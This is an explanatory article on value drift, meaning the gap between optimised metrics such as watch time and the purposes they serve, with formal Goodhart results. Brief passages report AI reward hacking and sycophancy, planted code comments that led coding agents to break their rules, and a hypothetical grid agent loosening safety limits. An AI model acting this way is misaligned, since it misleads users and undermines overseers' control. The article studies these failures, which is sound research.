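# Value drift in deployed AI systems: when the optimised metric stops serving its purpose

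## What value drift means and how a metric loses touch with its purpose

Value drift in a deployed AI system is a growing gap between the metric the system optimises and the purpose its makers chose that metric to serve. Most known examples come from recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products each user sees. Chatbots that learn from users' ratings have the same problem. The metric can keep rising, and the product can look successful to the people who run it, while users get less of what they came for.

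Before 2012, for example, YouTube's search and suggestion features favoured videos that attracted clicks. Cristos Goodrow spent over a decade building the recommender. His post on YouTube's blog, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), describes how a viewer looking for footage of a Wimbledon match could click on one promising thumbnail after another and each time find a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company shifted its emphasis to watch time. Views immediately dropped by 20%, and the company accepted the loss. That September, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* told video makers that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found".

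That inference has exceptions, and Goodrow later gave late nights spent on random videos as an example from experience. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars, which it called "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict the ratings that viewers who skipped the survey would have given. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of two goals in its guide for creators. But Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

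### Metrics, proxies and trust

The *target value* of a system is what its makers or users want it to achieve, which in YouTube's case is satisfied viewers. Usually nobody can measure it directly, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that correlates with it. A proxy becomes an *optimised metric* once training, ranking or launch decisions push it up. Watch time was a reasonable proxy for satisfaction when YouTube only consulted it, but from 2012 the company was also trying to increase it.

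Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, when writing about the auditing of British universities. Others had similar ideas at about the same time as Goodhart, and versions of the closely related Campbell's law, on the corruption of social indicators, date from 1969.

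Platforms mostly optimise what users do. *Engagement* is any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. *Retention* is the active choice to come back, which companies often measure by daily active users. Both definitions follow *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a one-day workshop with practitioners from seven large platforms. Engagement is a useful proxy, as the workshop found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users than showing posts chronologically.

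*Trust*, by contrast, is the expectation that a system will serve its user well. Someone may open a video app every evening out of habit and expect little from it, while someone else relies completely on a medical reference site but visits it only twice a year. Visit counts don't show which of them trusts the service. A company can ask them, and their answers are *stated preferences*, as opposed to preferences it infers from behaviour. In remarks reported by Search Engine Journal in 2025, YouTube's Todd Beaupré similarly distinguished what viewers do from "how do they feel about the time they're spending".

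Attitudes are much harder to track than use. According to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, even large product changes at Facebook generally had no statistically significant effect on whether users felt the company cared about them. One document described such measures as often too noisy for everyday product decisions. These results don't show whether trust changed, so a team deciding on a new feature will usually have a precise figure for use and almost no information about trust.

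A chatbot's optimised metric is often the output of a *reward model*, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to score the chatbot's answers during training. *Reward hacking* is raising the score in ways that fail or harm the intended goal. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, gives the example of a chatbot that writes overlong answers because its reward model has come to associate length with quality. Another form is *sycophancy*, saying what pleases the user instead of what is accurate or warranted. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

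### Four levels at which a platform "maximises" something

The claim that a platform maximises engagement can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective.

| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | Whether a team or the whole company is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
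| Holdback goals | Whether a team's work over 6–12 months paid off | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch tests | Whether to release a feature, after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking weights | Which items appear first in a feed | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

At the company level, a gap opens between metric and purpose when no goal represents the target value. A count of daily active users includes everyone who comes back, whatever the reason, so every team can meet its targets while satisfaction declines. The choice of company metric also affects many parts of a product. Fortune's sources said that YouTube's two new company metrics of 2019, total time on site and "quality watch time", would help determine search results and how ads run, as well as recommendations.

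For holdback goals, a company keeps a *holdout group*, randomly chosen users who stay on the older version, and compares everyone else with them. This comparison will not show damage that appears after it ends or that reaches both groups. If a ranking change leads video makers to produce more clickbait, users in the holdout group see it too, and the difference between the groups stays near zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers report being sensitive to ranking changes in ways that experiments on individual users do not capture.

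Launch tests are *A/B tests*, randomised comparisons of two versions on live users. They last one or two weeks, which is too short to observe retention over a year, so teams rely on *surrogate metrics*, short-term measures that they expect to predict the long-term outcome. If YouTube had judged its 2012 change by views alone, it would have rejected the change because views fell 20%, yet the company later reported that retention rose in the long run. The opposite error, approving a change that lifts clicks for two weeks but puts people off over two years, is harder to notice.

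At the lowest level, a ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of predictions:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × (expected watch time) + …

Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms. The sum can fail to serve its purpose if it contains nothing about whether the user will be glad to have seen the item, or if the weights are wrong. The right weights are hard to find, even for a company that knows it wants retention. Experiments must be large and long, so they can test only a few combinations, and records of past use mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users. The right weights may also vary by device. PPC Land reported in 2026 that, according to Beaupré, viewing time can count for more on a television, while likes and dislikes can be more informative on a phone, where tapping a button is easier.

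The levels also explain how YouTube and Mozilla could both be right. A company can sincerely aim for satisfaction while its formula still gives most of the weight to predicted engagement.

### How the gap grows under an unchanged metric

A metric can drift away from the target value even if the company never changes it, and one reason is that optimisation gets stronger. Suppose an item's score is the sum of its true value and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. On average, half of an item's score is then value and half is error, so an item that scores 2 has an expected value of 1, and an item that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. A better prediction model or a larger catalogue raises the winning items' scores. If those scores rise from 2 to 6, the expected gap between score and value widens from 1 to 3. Users still gain from each increase in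 this mild case, but formal versions of Goodhart's law describe conditions under which the gain stops or becomes a loss.

An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found something like the harsher case. Users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. This is only a correlation, and a widely seen post also reaches people who never chose to follow its author.

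Users also change as they learn what a product is like, so their early reactions can mislead. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its formula, which mainly let in more clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Some people also learn to use the signals for their own ends. A 2019 study of Twitter found users reporting and dismissing posts to benefit their own account or a favourite cause. Such a report is weak evidence of the post's quality, but it looks the same in the data as an honest one.

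Creators adapt too, and they have money at stake. By September 2012, YouTube had heard from some who had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish them, and from others who had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. The company warned that neither change was likely to work. Creators act on what they believe about the ranking, whether or not they are correct. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of comment moderation, cites research in which creators asked followers for comments because they thought comments brought wider promotion, and some suspected that toxic comments helped.

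*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this competition as a game. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how many tricks to add. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and refuse an item that leaves them worse off than their alternatives. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user will accept. In equilibrium, better content tends to carry more tricks, because viewers will put up with more padding and hype in a good video before they give up on it. The researchers also found this pattern in Twitter data. Users can end up worse off than if the platform had picked at random among acceptable items, since random picks give creators no reason to add tricks. The model assumes that users judge every item correctly in advance, so the harm does not depend on fooling them.

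*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation in which artificial authors rewrote documents over 20 rounds to rank higher with an unchanging language model. Across six subject areas, the features that the ranking favoured became a poorer guide to quality as judged independently, though the trajectory varied considerably between areas.

YouTube is still acting against some of the people who supply its videos. In January 2026 it terminated 16 channels that had done very well by number of views, with 4.7 billion between them, in a crackdown on "AI slop", or cheap machine-made content, according to Constantin (2026) in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Constantin reports that the crackdown has created its own proxy problem, because the ranking now favours hosts who appear on camera over people who make their videos themselves but never show their faces. In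 October the company also took steps to reduce the reach of low-effort reuploads in Shorts, its feed of short videos, according to Oberoi (2026) in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*.

Retraining can widen the gap, because a recommender learns from reactions to the items it has shown. An item it doesn't show early on gathers no evidence in its favour. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) isolated this effect in a simulation where users reacted at random, so an item's success did not reflect its quality. Early engagement still predicted later exposure almost perfectly when items were ranked by overall popularity. The link was weaker when the ranking covered only accounts that a user followed. It disappeared under collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked, so the effect depends on the recommender's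 design.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform, in which a campaign altered at most one in 400 of the videos a user received each day. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The researchers concluded that the recommender had adapted to the intervention. The usage figures do not show whether people were glad of the extra hours at night.

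The company also cannot see the problem in data that its own system has shaped. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a feed ranks items by both predicted engagement and quality, the items users saw are a skewed sample, so the company cannot infer the true relation between engagement and quality from them.

### Other meanings of the term

Researchers who study language models use "value drift" to mean a change in the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Most of the change came early, when the models learned from example answers.

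"Goal drift" often means an AI agent departing from its instructions during a long task. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and planted comments in the code that argued against it. In one setting, GPT-5 mini was breaking its rule in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks.

"Concept drift" is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. For example, a fraud detector may start to miss cases when fraudsters adopt new methods. Concept drift lowers accuracy, but value drift can occur without any loss of accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recommender whose accuracy in offline tests holds steady while user satisfaction falls.

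Writers use these terms differently. Young uses "goal drift or concept drift", treating the two as synonyms, for a gap between the goal people intended and the goal the system has. An Alignment Forum entry by Dakara uses "value drift" for any change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system. YouTube before 2012 would not fit that definition, because its software kept favouring clicks, as its engineers had designed it to.

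## Formal results on optimising an incomplete metric

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have studied mathematically when optimising an incomplete measure leaves people worse off than before. In these cases the system works as designed, but its objective leaves something out, as YouTube's early focus on clicks did. The results apply to any proxy, whether it counts clicks or predicts human ratings.

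### A model with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world as L attributes, and a person prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person can describe only J of the attributes to a machine, where J is smaller than L, and gives it a score that rises with each of those J. The machine then changes the state in small steps, within the resource limits, until the score is as high as possible.

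Suppose a team divides ten units of effort between x, which its metric counts, and y, which the metric omits. On a video platform, x might be how well the feed holds attention and y how far viewers can rely on what they see. The true value is √x + √y, so each additional unit of either adds less than the last.

| Effort on x (measured) | Effort on y (not measured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
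| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The metric improves with every row. True value improves only until x reaches 5, and by x = 8 the whole gain is lost. The last unit of x lowers true value the most, because it removes the last of y. A team that checked its metric as x rose from 2 to 5 would have seen the metric and true value rise together, and so had real evidence that the metric worked.

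Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute outside the score ends at its minimum, as y does here. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. In the example, value cannot fall below 3.16 because effort cannot be negative. Their main theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimising without end drives value below any given level, however low, if the minimum of at least one attribute outside the score is low enough. This holds for any choice of J attributes and for any algorithm that keeps raising the score.

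Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful.

An invented recommender illustrates the theorem. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They start from a chronological or random feed and include only revenue and engagement quality in the metric. Total value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Every other pair of attributes also eventually leads to a loss. These results come from the model's formulas, not from any platform's data.

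According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang have proved that an agent that optimises a finite set of measures must under-invest in the qualities those measures omit. Under-investment is much less severe than ruin, but it is also more plausible for a real company.

### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the score at regular intervals or switch the machine off. This alone does not help in the worst case, because a machine might give up a vast amount of an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. The only safe response to such a machine is to switch it off at once.

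They therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it takes from uncounted attributes only what it needs to raise the counted ones. The person can then do well by counting the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Near the current state, any change that raises the score also raises value. Once the state has moved and the sensitivities have changed, the person must switch to a new score.

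In the example, increasing x slightly at x = 2 adds value at a rate of 0.35 per unit, compared with 0.18 for y, so the team should count x. At x = 8 the rates are reversed, so the team should count y. At x = 5 the rates are equal and no further gain is possible.

This repair requires people to know which attribute currently matters most. That is difficult because they left some attributes out of the score for being hard to measure. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. For example, a team that evaluated the version of Facebook's feed with fewer quality terms after one month would have revised its metric in the wrong direction.

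Another fix is to forbid the system from changing anything outside the score. Every gain in the score is then a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining this rule with regular updates leads to the best possible state under some further assumptions. But the rule requires protecting attributes that nobody has listed. A company can block any launch that worsens certain other measures, such as complaints or reports of abuse, but this protects only what those measures cover.

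### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The resource model covers one mechanism, in which effort moves away from what the metric leaves out. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the statistical link between a proxy and a goal. The platform examples below do not come from their paper.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of noise described earlier, where choosing high scores also means choosing large errors. Some videos have long watch times because they are good, and others because people fell asleep while they were playing. The second kind will be overrepresented at the top of the ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest variant to beat, since a statistician can discount each score by its expected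 error. Discounting changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others, as happens when new videos have few views.

In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which people observed the link between the metric and the goal. Among people who watch for between 20 and 60 minutes a day, those who watch longer may well be more satisfied. At five hours a day, the extra viewing replaces sleep, and the old relationship is a poor guide to satisfaction. Sometimes the analysts fitted a curve that was accurate enough within the old range but too simple to hold outside it. In other cases the relationship changes beyond some point, and the analysts could not have discovered this from any amount of data from the old range.

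A company can also raise the metric in a way that does not advance the goal, which is called *causal Goodhart*. Viewers who enjoy a video often start another, so the number of videos started is a fair sign of enjoyment. If the platform makes the next video play automatically, that number rises without viewers enjoying the videos more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured over-optimisation in training, explains overlong chatbot answers the same way. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length alone does not make answers better.

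*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other people with their own aims. A seller of phone cases might pay people to watch its advertisements to the end on hundreds of accounts, so that the recommender treats the advertisements as popular. The platform can also create the incentive, as when YouTube's creators lengthened their videos to gain more minutes of viewing. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

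The variants often occur together, but they need different remedies. More data reduces noise but doesn't fix the autoplay problem, for which the company needs an experiment that measures enjoyment separately. More data may not help against the seller either, because the seller can pay for more views.

### Why the tails of the error matter

Even when a metric's error is pure noise, optimising the metric can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. They treat optimisation as selecting only the items whose M is above a threshold, and continually raising that threshold.

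The effect on G then depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. Adult heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Video views have a heavy one, since a few videos get many thousands of times the average. An item with an extremely high score is probably excellent if extreme errors are rarer than extreme quality, but if they are more common, it is probably an ordinary item with an enormous error.

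| Goal | Error | What stricter selection does to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps raising it, while the correlation among selected items slowly fades |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Raises it, then makes no difference |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Raises it, then lowers it towards the average of all items |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Keeps raising it, and the metric becomes an almost perfect guide |
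| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Among the top items, higher scores go with lower value |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the metric is useless and strong when it is harmful. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest as a rule of thumb that if the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, a team should not select more strictly than the top 14%. By the same rule, selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender that picks ten videos out of a million selects the top 0.001%. But the threshold also depends on the goal. In one of their cases with two power laws, selection becomes harmful only when it is as strict as about one item in four million.

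In the third row of the table, "harm" means that the gains from earlier selection are lost, leaving the selected items no better than a random draw. A worse result is possible if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where errors average zero at every level of quality but have heavier tails for worse items. Selection then favours worse and worse items without limit. On a video platform, most bad videos would get the attention they deserved, but a few would spread enormously.

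*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers usually add a penalty during training for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. They hope that a model close to the original cannot go badly wrong. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, however, a chatbot can reach any average score by very rarely giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Its KL divergence from the original stays almost zero, and it is no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, loosening the penalty raises usefulness without limit.

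Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. This result is reassuring for those two models, but the researchers add that independence probably fails in practice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When goal and error follow a joint bell curve, the expected goal among items scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

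(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this gives m/2, the even split between value and error described earlier. The term a + c is the covariance between goal and metric. Under bell curves, then, a metric that starts out positively correlated with the goal goes on helping, however strict the selection.

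Heavy-tailed errors remove this guarantee. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to occur when the goal's value is low, and selection drives that value to its minimum of zero. It reaches zero faster when the error's tail is lighter, although independent errors do more damage when their tails are heavier. A company would therefore need to know both the shape of the error's distribution and how the error varies with the goal to predict the outcome.

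### When a reward is hackable

All these results describe what optimisation does on average or in the long run. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether it could go wrong at all. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B).

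In other words, some switch looks like an improvement and makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable: the robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can never raise its score by doing less useful work. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Ignoring small differences in value can be just as risky. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

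Leaving things out of a metric is therefore sometimes safe, but Skalse and colleagues prove that it almost never is once policies can mix actions in any proportion. The total reward of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Given two different sets of weights, some small change in the mixture raises one sum and lowers the other, unless both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same reward. This result does not apply to a company that only chooses between a handful of finished versions, because for any finite set of policies there is some useful pair of proxy and true reward where raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. A ranking formula with hundreds of adjustable parameters is much closer to the case where policies can mix actions freely.

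Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative. A single harmful switch between policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would make that switch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an existing base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

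The two definitions can disagree in the example with ten units of effort. Suppose a company starts at x = 2 and guarantees that y will never fall below 3. Maximising the metric then leads to x = 7, where value is 4.38, up from 4.24 at the start. The metric therefore passes the looser comparison, but it fails Skalse and colleagues' definition because moving from x = 5 to x = 7 raises the metric and lowers value. The looser comparison is the right one for deciding whether the system is better than nothing, but it does not show that users had more value at x = 5.

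### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

A reward can also be wrong because it treats a means as an end, an error that human feedback tends to produce. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and pick them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this difference can matter a great deal.

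One example has three states. The common state gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it rarely succeeds. When it does, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the common state. If the goal is worth 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

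Suppose the designer's reward function is slightly wrong and gives the intermediate state +1 because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under this function, completing rounds yields about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 1, so an agent that optimises it will reach that state and stay there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible average in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly conflating means and ends has this result, provided that the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

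The standard way of learning rewards from human choices is likely to confuse immediate reward with future benefit. It assumes that people choose what is rewarding now, but people also choose what they expect to benefit them later. When the data compare single steps, the learned reward matches a state's expected future benefit instead of its immediate reward.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot visit highly rewarding states often but can visit promising, unrewarding states any number of times. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learned from transcripts of good sessions. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards recovery that the therapist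 can keep repeating, whereas a cured patient leaves. A dating app has the same structure, since promising conversations can go on for years and a lasting relationship ends the subscription. The theorem covers only the three-state example, so these cases are analogies.

### Goldilocks' law

A natural response is to specify the objective better. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information that would take. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. The threshold is no higher than what an agent with no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes could achieve. Such an agent is useless but harmless, because it would not know how to do much damage.

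Under the paper's assumptions, an objective that keeps a capable agent above the threshold must contain at least D / p bits of information about what people want. D grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. Most specific outcomes are unattainable in practice, so p is tiny, and the designer has to describe a very long list of acceptable alternatives.

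In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid's software and scores higher when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which risks a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid this if someone thought of it, but there are too many other possibilities to list.

Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent instead. They prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation that does better than the harmless, ignorant agent. Under this result, which they call "Goldilocks' law", the right amount of optimisation is useful but too much leads to catastrophe. In the example with ten units of effort, every point between x = 2 and x = 8 is better than the start, and x = 5 is best. The theorem shows that a useful strength exists but gives no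 method for finding it. In practice, developers keep the trained system close to an earlier version or stop training early, and both methods also give up some of the benefit.

The bound on information assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the required information would still be enormous. They also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. They leave open how far continual updates would help, and whether systems that developers train and then freeze behave the same way.

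### Where value drift fits among alignment problems

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) separates problems that are often grouped together as "misalignment". *Outer misalignment* occurs when developers specify an objective that differs from what they want. *Inner misalignment* is a gap between the specified objective and what the trained system does. It would exist even with a perfect objective, because data, computing power and the model are all limited. For example, a vision model trained on photographs of insects among leaves may learn to look for leaves, and then fail to recognise an insect indoors. A Goodhart failure occurs when strong optimisation makes either gap much worse.

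Value drift in a recommender is mostly outer misalignment, a flaw in the objective that matters more as the system optimises harder. A better recommender finds more of the cases in which watch time and satisfaction differ. If users would still be badly served by a system that achieved its metric perfectly, the objective is at fault. But inner misalignment, a flaw in what the model has learned, can look the same from outside. Even if survey ratings were an ideal objective, YouTube's model for predicting the missing ratings might have learned patterns that hold only for people who answer surveys.

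The two problems need different repairs. Adding survey data to a ranking formula corrects an objective that left satisfaction out, but to correct a predictor that misjudges silent users, the company would have to find some of those users and ask them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar combination for language models. It offers a hypothesis to organise many observations: developers compress many human values into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same mark. Optimisation then finds such cases, and the evaluator and the model adapt to each other in ways that can preserve the blind spots. The paper also lists "goal misgeneralization" among the terms closely related to reward hacking, whereas Maier and colleagues would count it as an inner problem, so readers cannot rely on the labels alone.

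Maier and colleagues also argue that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The tail results support the second claim better than the first, because they include cases where a proxy keeps working indefinitely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the more cautious view that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

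### Do the assumptions hold on real platforms?

Real platforms violate most of the assumptions behind the most pessimistic theorems. They revise their metrics, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time and then to surveys, so a proof about a fixed proxy applies only to the periods between revisions, which can last for years.

Resources can also grow. A viewer's day has 24 hours and a screen has a limited number of slots, but better technology can make the same hour more useful. Suppose the ten units of effort become twenty and the team spends them all on x. Value is then √20, or 4.47, which is the most that ten units could achieve. Users are better off than at the start, and a survey comparing the two dates would show an improvement. An even split, however, would have produced a value of 6.32. Growth can therefore hide the loss from neglecting other attributes, because the loss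 appears only in comparison with a better alternative that was never built.

The value one person gets from one app is also unlikely to become "arbitrarily low", because that person can leave, as in Immorlica and colleagues' model of clickbait. The option to leave limits the loss, though the loss may still be large if the person's friends or customers are all on the same platform. It does not protect people outside the platform, who may suffer from a rumour that spreads there. It protects users only to the extent that they act on their own judgement, and models of impulsive choice give reason to doubt that they do.

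The goal and the error are almost certainly not independent. A misleading thumbnail attracts clicks by promising more than the video delivers, which links large errors to poor videos. But Immorlica and colleagues found that better content tends to carry more tricks, which links large errors to good videos. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the form of this dependence can change the result, so theory alone is not enough to determine whether a given metric is in a benign or a harmful range.

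Many platform metrics have an upper limit. A predicted chance of a click, for example, cannot exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. But a bounded metric can still be a poor guide among the options it scores highest, as in the attic-cleaning robot example, where the proxy never exceeds 1.

Most of these models hold users' tastes fixed, but a recommender may change what its users want, which can make matters worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple case in which a user's stated preference drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. In the simulation, the designers tested 100,000 versions of a recommender on a model of the user that underestimated this drift. Across all versions, the test score and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best test score reached 61,099 in the test but 986 in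 true satisfaction, while the best version available would have reached 56,539 in true satisfaction.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this toy example is not compelling evidence about practice. The example does show why a good correlation on past data is weak support for a launch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends checking a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide. For a recommender, that means measuring what happens to people after the system has had time to change them.

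## Models of how engagement and user trust come apart

Clicks and viewing time depend on users' habits, limited self-control, opinions about the algorithm and ability to leave. Several groups of economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models of this behaviour. The models explain how users can spend more time on a service while getting less from it, and why the company running it may not notice.

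### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest would have preferred it moved out of reach.

Their model describes a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. A reflective self knows what the person wants from the visit, and an impulsive self reacts only to the latest item. Four numbers determine what happens:

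- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- W is what the person would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self stays interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While the reflective self is interested, the person gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, every further item costs W and gives nothing back. The person leaves as soon as an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The chance of at least one surplus item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) surplus items on average. Putting the two phases together gives

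expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose W = 1 and q = 0.9. In the third column of the table, v stays at 1.5 and only p changes. In the last column, more compulsive items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so v = 1.5 + 0.4p.

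| p | Session length | Utility if v stays at 1.5 | Utility if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user has quit) | 0 | 0 |

With v fixed, the user quits as soon as p exceeds 5/6. A company that made its feed steadily more compulsive would see sessions grow from 10 items to 15 and then lose the user without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of zero, no better off than without the app.

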